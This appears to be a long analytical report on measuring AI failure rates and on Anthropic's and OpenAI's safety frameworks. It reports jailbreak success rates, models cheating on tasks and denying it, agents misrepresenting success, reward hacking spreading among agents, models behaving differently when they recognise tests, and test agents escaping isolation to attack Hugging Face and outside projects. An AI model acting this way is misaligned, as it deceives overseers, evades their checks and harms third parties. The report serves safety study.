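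A failure rate measured before a jailbreak is published can greatly underestimate the failure rate afterwards. Suppose a model gets 10,000 dangerous requests a month. If each has a 0.3% chance of success, about 30 will succeed. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that works half the time, and half of the people making these requests adopt it, about 2,500 will succeed, even though the model and its result on the old test haven't changed.

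*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reported that 15% to 50% of successful attacks on one model also worked on another. A developer can therefore face a working jailbreak on the day it releases a model, before anyone has attacked that model.

So far, skilled attackers at these competitions have compromised every model. In 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The average success rate was only 3.4%, but The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported that every model was compromised at least once. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reported the same outcome for 13 newer models after more than 272,000 attacks.

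Attackers also differ in skill. In the tracker's competition figures, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model. An average over all of them understates what the best can do, and a determined criminal group would recruit the best. For deliberate misuse, it's therefore more useful to know how long skilled attackers need to find a working jailbreak, and how many kinds of dangerous request it works on, than what share of attempts fail.

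Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers, so their forecasts are likely too low for attackers who do.

### Real use differs from the test

Ordinary changes in wording can also push a model's failure rate far from the measured one. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the model, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. A test that included the original wording but not that rewording would badly underestimate the risk.

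Averages over a few scenarios have a similar weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% average could come from cheating in 20% of runs of one scenario and in no runs of the other 24. If so, its cheating rate in real use would depend almost entirely on how often users create that scenario.

Different tests of the same models give very different results. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a 4.1% failure rate on Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. If the maximum failure rate were 5%, both models would pass the first test and fail the second. Regulators who set a maximum failure rate therefore also need to specify the test.

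Failure rates also depend on the instructions a model receives. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time without a warning and 8.5% of the time with the strictest warning, although four models cheated more after a warning. A developer could therefore pass a test by adding a warning that its customers never use.

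Evaluators also tend to test agents one at a time, while companies increasingly run them in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that cheating spreads. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Failures that spread this way aren't independent, so even if single agents rarely fail, most of a team could occasionally fail together.

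Measuring failures in real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but developers can do it only once people are using the model. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly realistic set of tasks may mislead if the model can tell that it's being tested. To test this for cheating, peralice placed models in an environment that offers an easy way to cheat, with and without a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author stresses that the experiment took only a couple of days and is tentative.

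Anthropic has found signs of the same trend with tools that examine a model's internal activity. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a meaningful choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how to adjust the measured failure rates.

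Models do not always behave better when they think someone is watching. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its performance, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

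This fits peralice's result better than it first appears, because the added line told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to stating the benchmark's purpose. A model that guesses a test's purpose correctly may behave better than usual, and one that guesses wrongly may behave worse. It is plausible but unproven that more capable models guess correctly more often. If they do, their test results will increasingly overstate how well they normally behave.

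### Harder to monitor

An evaluator can count only the failures that somebody notices. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures on cheating cover only the cases its tools detected and may miss others. The problem is bigger when agents work for hours and produce far more than a person could read, so developers use other AI models to check the agents' actions and written reasoning. Asking the agent itself is a poor alternative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most denied it when asked.

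A model is monitorable to the extent that others can catch it when it does something undesirable. In its tests of new models, the institute has tracked several properties that monitorability depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) predicts from two indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

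The same measured failure rate may be weaker evidence of safety for a more capable model, because evaluators may miss more of its failures. If they catch 90% of an older model's failures but only 30% of a newer one's, they need three times as many trials with no detected failures to support the same upper limit on the newer model's failure rate. They can estimate the share of failures they miss by planting known ones, but a capable model's own failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

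Running more trials does not correct for test recognition, because a model that behaves unusually well in tests may do so in every trial. Evaluators would have to require a lower measured failure rate. If the true rate had to stay below 1% and the ratios in peralice's experiment applied generally, Fable 5.1 would need a measured rate below about 0.93%, and Fable 5.2 one below about 0.2%. One small experiment is far too little to justify these numbers, but the calculation shows why a single pass mark could be too lenient for a model that recognises tests.

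This reason for strictness is separate from the argument about severity, because it would apply even if the two models could do the same amount of harm. It also means developers could justify a looser limit by showing that their tests predict real behaviour. If a model fails more often in tests than in real use, as OpenAI's six models did, its measured failure rate is already higher than its real one, so it needs no extra margin to cover the gap between tests and real use.

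OpenAI has started tracking the gap between failure rates in tests and in real use, which could eventually let evaluators set a separate margin for each model. This will work for failures common enough to appear in both. If a catastrophic failure has never happened in either, evaluators can't measure the gap and can only guess whether the margin for ordinary failures still applies.

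## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from fixed safeguard levels to stronger arguments

For catastrophic failures, evaluators usually have no measured rate to compare with a pass mark. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, does not depend on such a rate. As models become more capable, it calls for safeguards that withstand stronger attackers and for better arguments that the models are safe. Since February 2026, however, Anthropic has presented many of the strictest requirements as recommendations for the whole industry rather than as its own commitments.

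### From safety levels to version 3.4

Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other company had such a policy. The policy tied stricter sets of safeguards to capability thresholds and called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined.

If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels", a risk limit expressed in words rather than numbers.

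| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels with listed controls; commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Required outcomes in place of many listed controls; end of some numerical rules for testing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that ASL-3 security has to stop |
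| 3.0 | February 2026 | End of the pause commitment; separate company plans and industry recommendations; regular risk reports |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Clearer definition of faster AI progress; new threshold for novel weapons; a bigger role for Anthropic's oversight trust in external review |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research |

The levels changed what Anthropic built. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. To meet the standard, it developed filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In the same month, version 2.2 of the policy dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared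 jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft.

Version 3.4 was still in use in mid-November 2026, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, examined how Anthropic was applying it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its buffer and its lists

The numbers in the early policy covered how to run the tests, not how many failures were acceptable. The policy set a 6× buffer between a model and a capability threshold, so that the model could be scaled up considerably before it became dangerous. It also called for evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do.

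In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. Version 2.0 replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It also replaced the 1% rule with a requirement that evaluators match the effort they expected from real adversaries.

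Like forecasts of rare failures, the buffer relied on extrapolation. If nobody can say whether a model is 3× or 12× away from a threshold, requiring a 6× buffer achieves little. But the specific number allowed Anthropic to discover that it had fallen short, which would have been much harder with an informal estimate.

Anthropic dropped fixed lists of future safeguards because it found them "overly rigid". When it wrote the first version of the policy, language models were essentially chat programs. They can now browse the web, run code and act on their own over many steps. A list written for those earlier programs would have missed much of what now needs protecting. The current policy describes the argument a developer should make and the attackers it has to consider.

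The thresholds also proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

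The timing of Anthropic's change to its threshold for automated research looks awkward. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. In Anthropic's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before the threshold required one.

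### What becomes stricter at each threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. For each, it gives a recommendation for all frontier developers and a plan for Anthropic alone:

| Threshold | Who must not be able to cause a catastrophe | Recommended protection | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Safeguards against jailbreaks; precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
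| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Well-funded, well-staffed groups | The same to a higher standard; roughly security level 4 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system itself | Limited access, code review, monitoring and tests of the model's tendencies | Report on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
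| Automated research | Groups backed by leading states, company insiders and the AI itself | All of these to a greater degree; roughly security level 4 | Security research, comprehensive logs, alignment tests, attacks on its own safeguards and reports with external review |

The security levels come from RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Level 4 should stop theft by state-level attackers.

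For known weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Attackers should find the safeguards hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". This wording leaves room for some failures. A jailbreak that works once, or that the developer blocks within a day, need not defeat the argument, which depends on how hard it is to find a jailbreak that keeps working.

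The novel-weapons threshold applies when a model can replace one of the few hundred specialists who could design a weapon with consequences as bad as COVID-19's or worse. The recommended measures are similar "but to a higher standard". Even a group with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

Requiring safeguards to resist more capable attackers tightens the acceptable failure rate, even if the requirement doesn't state a rate. Suppose a filter lets through 1 in 1,000 attempts by amateurs and 1 in 20 by a funded team of experts. If a developer can accept at most 1 in 1,000 from anyone capable of using the answers, the filter is good enough while the requirement covers only amateurs. Once it covers experts too, the filter's failure rate against them must fall by a factor of 50.

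For misaligned AI, the kind of evidence needed changes as capability rises. The developer has to argue that its systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. At first, this can be a fairly simple argument based on the system's limited abilities. Once the system is too capable for that argument to be convincing, the developer needs evidence that it is unwilling to commit sabotage or that others would catch it. Unwillingness is harder to test than inability, especially in a model that recognises tests. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it, partly because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

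Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one year. If training normally becomes 9 times more effective each year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, doubling the speed would make it 9² = 81 times more effective in a year.

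At this point the recommendations cover even the threat of a malicious chief executive. They also call for "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems may by then produce much of the safety evidence and could manipulate it. Checking one model with another does not solve this problem if both have the same hidden fault.

The recommended security is the same at the novel-weapons and automated-research thresholds, although the second adds leading states to the list of attackers. RAND's level 5, which aims to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions, seems the natural match for those attackers. But RAND considers that level "currently not possible", so recommending it would amount to recommending that developers stop.

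Anthropic sets no permitted failure rate for any of the four thresholds and doesn't define a "strong argument". It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. The American aircraft rule also states its standard in words, but its guidance attaches a figure to "extremely improbable", and a regulator decides whether the manufacturer has met it. Anthropic would like third parties to judge developers' arguments eventually, but for now its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide.

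Some of Anthropic's commitments are easier to check. Its filters for known weapons must remain at least as robust as its first ones, and this fixed reference point prevents small declines from accumulating. Another goal was to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system. A test that finds no jailbreaks is therefore more informative, but the goal measures how well Anthropic searches for failures and doesn't limit how often they can occur.

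### The argument against being strict alone

Anthropic's main reason for separating its plans from its recommendations is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to add safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace of development. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. A stricter standard at one company could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

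A small invented example shows what the argument depends on. Two developers have equal numbers of users. The careful one's model adds 1 unit of risk a year and the careless one's adds 3, for a total of 4. If the careful developer withdraws its model and all its users switch, the total rises to 6. If only a fraction s of them switch, the total is

3 + 3s

This is below 4 whenever fewer than a third of the users switch. So the argument holds only if there is a rival that is both clearly more dangerous and a ready substitute. It is weakest for the developer with the most capable model, because users who leave can't get the same dangerous abilities from its rivals.

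The example leaves out any influence on other companies, which could work in either direction. A developer that falls behind may lose influence, as Anthropic fears. But Anthropic's first policy was stricter than anything its rivals had, and by its own account OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still defends this "Race to the Top". He argues that job candidates reward responsible companies, which pushes the others to copy them, and that the effect is stronger when the responsible company is in the lead. Evidently, a company can help by being stricter than its rivals when the added safeguards are not too burdensome. The collective action argument is about safeguards so burdensome that rivals would rather overtake the company than copy it.

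Anthropic also made commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match them or delay until it can. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt without too great a burden, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

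These commitments don't cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close in capability and only some are careful. A single reckless competitor releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

### When a decision rests on marginal risk

The same reasoning can justify releasing a dangerous model because its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk from other developers' models, is small. OpenAI's policy has a comparable provision. But every developer can use this argument at once. If ten companies each add a tenth of an unacceptable risk, each can truthfully say that its own share is small.

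Anthropic therefore attached conditions. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also publish the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must both explicitly approve the risk report.

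The extra approval makes the argument harder to use quietly, but both bodies belong to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) also noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Critics and replies

The most detailed outside assessment comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that they began with a rather negative view of the policy and became more positive as they studied it.

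They object most to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, which they think makes it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have broken a public promise, which would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have brought in regulators. A report that admits a high risk and defends the release will attract much less attention. Pausing would also have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

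Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, agreed that moving away from this implied promise was the biggest change. But the promise was never absolute, since the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version went much further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In their view, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not follow, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

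This change loosens the policy even if the resulting safeguards are the same, because Anthropic no longer has to justify doing less. Instead, anyone who wants stronger safeguards has to show that the conditions for them exist, usually without access to the evidence.

Anthropic replies partly that reaching a threshold used to trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Williams and Freund accept this and prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They think it would have been worse to leave the promise in place and use the exception, because Anthropic would then have had a motive to understate its marginal risk. Anthropic's reply is persuasive about very expensive safeguards, but it does not explain why the company promised so little in their place. Williams and Freund suggest affordable additions,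 such as a minimum budget for safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain level of capability.

They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They argue that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Amodei's November essay partly meets this criticism by proposing laws that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

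### Risk reports and their reviewers

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives its main claims about misalignment in words rather than numbers. For example, it says the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert abilities and "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. A catastrophe might require both conditions. If they are independent and the words mean 20% and 5%, the chance of both is 1%. If the words mean 5% and 1%, the chance is 0.05%, which is 20 times lower, and a pass mark could fall between these two figures.

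External reviewers have assessed some of these arguments. METR (2026) did not think the first report, from February, adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk was low but said the models might already have crossed the automated-research threshold.

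Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reported that METR calculated it as 1.97 from the unredacted figures, though most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot judge the matter. Reviewers can publish their disagreement, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

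The August report also revealed that a required safeguard had been missing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters' failure rate on those conversations was therefore 100%, however strong the argument for using them. Webull reported that Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. The gap began under the old policy and lasted into the new one, and Anthropic did not catch it quickly under either.

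### A threshold met by expectation, and a six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. A day earlier it had judged that Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold. The policy allows both judgments because an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one.

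Acting on a forecast makes sense here because Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept confidential. As of 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than Anthropic had at the time, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company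 had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

This is a clear case of a developer becoming stricter because it expects a more capable model. The paragraph announcing the delay gives no failure rate or other measurable test for when the higher standard has been met. The policy does not appear to have required the delay, since its promise to wait applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, and Amodei described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Since April, though, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause when it isn't required to.

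The delay weakens the strongest version of the collective action argument, because Anthropic accepted it although its competitors had not agreed to do the same. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But accepting a short delay with tolerable consequences is compatible with the view that a long one would be self-defeating, and Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

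In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Amodei's essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks slowing down for that long probably requires an international agreement. He and Amodei both accept that a company acting alone can gain only a little time. They disagree about how much time safety needs, and a six-week delay does not resolve that disagreement.

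Anthropic said in its prospectus that it did not plan to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering revising its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep such development under human control, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing.

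## OpenAI's Astra: the first model rated Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to apply its written rule about halting development to a model called GPT-6 Astra. Amodei's six-week delay, by contrast, did not follow from a written rule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each. These are the thresholds in version 2, from April 2025:

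| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
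| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new, unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model's safeguards must also meet this standard during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. A model that can break into well-defended systems could do great damage before release if it were stolen or escaped during a test.

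### The same words for both levels

OpenAI uses "sufficiently minimize" for both the High and Critical levels and gives no number for either. If the phrase means the same remaining risk at both levels, a Critical model needs much stronger safeguards. Suppose the limit is 0.01 severe incidents a year, and that without safeguards a High model would cause 0.1 and a Critical model 10. Safeguards would have to cut the risk tenfold for the High model and a thousandfold for the Critical one. But "minimize" could also mean reducing the risk as far as is practicable, which might leave the Critical model far more dangerous. The definition of severe harm doesn't settle which meaning applies, because it has no separate categories for larger harms. OpenAI warns that a Critical biological capability could cause millions of deaths, but it words the standard the same way for millions of deaths as for thousands.

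OpenAI uses numbers to measure capability. In one test, models look for mistakes in laboratory procedures, and a score above 36.4%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves, suggests High capability. Astra scored 48.4%. The framework also calls for an "efficacy threshold", or pass mark, for each safeguard. OpenAI's public summary of Astra's safeguards gives measured rates but not these thresholds. OpenAI keeps the full report internal, partly because the details could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold how a filter works, but a weaker reason to withhold how often it may fail.

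An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

OpenAI may also loosen its safeguards on grounds of marginal risk. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that loosening its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. If every developer followed the last condition, none could loosen its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer, but the condition requires little if that developer has hardly any safeguards. OpenAI did not cite this provision when it announced that Astra's safeguards were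 sufficient.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards turned down to see everything they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

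The test used difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluators scored them.

Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. But those safeguards were not fully active during the evaluation, where the failure happened. Developers therefore need to include their own tests when they estimate N, the number of risky occasions. Running more trials to meet a stricter pass mark can add to the danger if the test environment is not secure.

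### A warning, a partial pause and a release

After the incident, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened its research systems. In a separate warning on 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of Astra's tool use.

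OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. Smaller runs continued so that researchers could check the safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

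On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given any model that rating. It released Astra two days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two long demonstrations that were part of the evidence for the rating. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and then only supervised it for safety. In the first demonstration, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. That version lacked some protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second, Astra found a way within 12 hours to turn an ordinary account on a well-defended operating system into one with full control.

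Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold requires success against "many" such systems, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious rating when the evidence was inconclusive.

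OpenAI was less strict about the rule that applied to a Critical model. Under version 2 of its framework, it was supposed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. It had also expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but it does not seem to have published an update before releasing Astra. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework. The system card still used version 2's definition of Critical, and at the end of September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices.

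OpenAI also did not halt all development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework requires more than a slowdown for a Critical model, although at that point OpenAI had only been unable to rule out that rating.

OpenAI could reply that the rule requires it only to specify a standard, not to publish one, and it may have specified one internally. On 1 September it published an outline of the standard. The safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from carrying out the attacks that define the threshold, and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But the same post announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether the standard or the result came first.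 The makers of IDx-DR had discussed their targets with the FDA before the trial, so nobody could fit the targets to the result.

### What a count of zero can support

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed a test that plants an easier target, called a honeypot, in the infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym problems. A model that can't solve its assigned problem can attack the honeypot instead and steal the answer. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran both models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

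The company has given slightly different figures for Sol elsewhere, 56% in *Path to Astra* and 48% in its launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's figure is zero in all three. What zero can support depends on the number of runs, and OpenAI's description of the test gives percentages instead. By the rule of three, the possibilities are:

| Runs without an attack | Highest attack rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
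|---|---|
| 75 | 4% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Other results from the same test suggest a minimum number of runs. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs, which requires at least 75 runs. It also arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases, which requires at least 401. If both figures cover the same runs as the zero attack rate, the true attack rate is probably below 0.75%. That would be a more than seventyfold improvement on Sol, but 0.75% is still far above the rates that aircraft regulators accept for a catastrophe.

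These limits apply only to situations like those in the test, which had just two kinds of planted target. OpenAI acknowledges that the result provides limited evidence about other tasks.

In a related test, the UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked external open-source projects, for example by inventing identities and offering the projects malicious code. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The lower result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. If the maximum acceptable failure rate were 2%, Astra would pass with the more explicit instructions but far exceed the limit without them.

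Astra often suspected that the institute's environment was a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger. But the institute pointed out that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their permitted scope.

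Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran far more trials. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts the rate below 0.015%. However, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

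### Half as many serious flags

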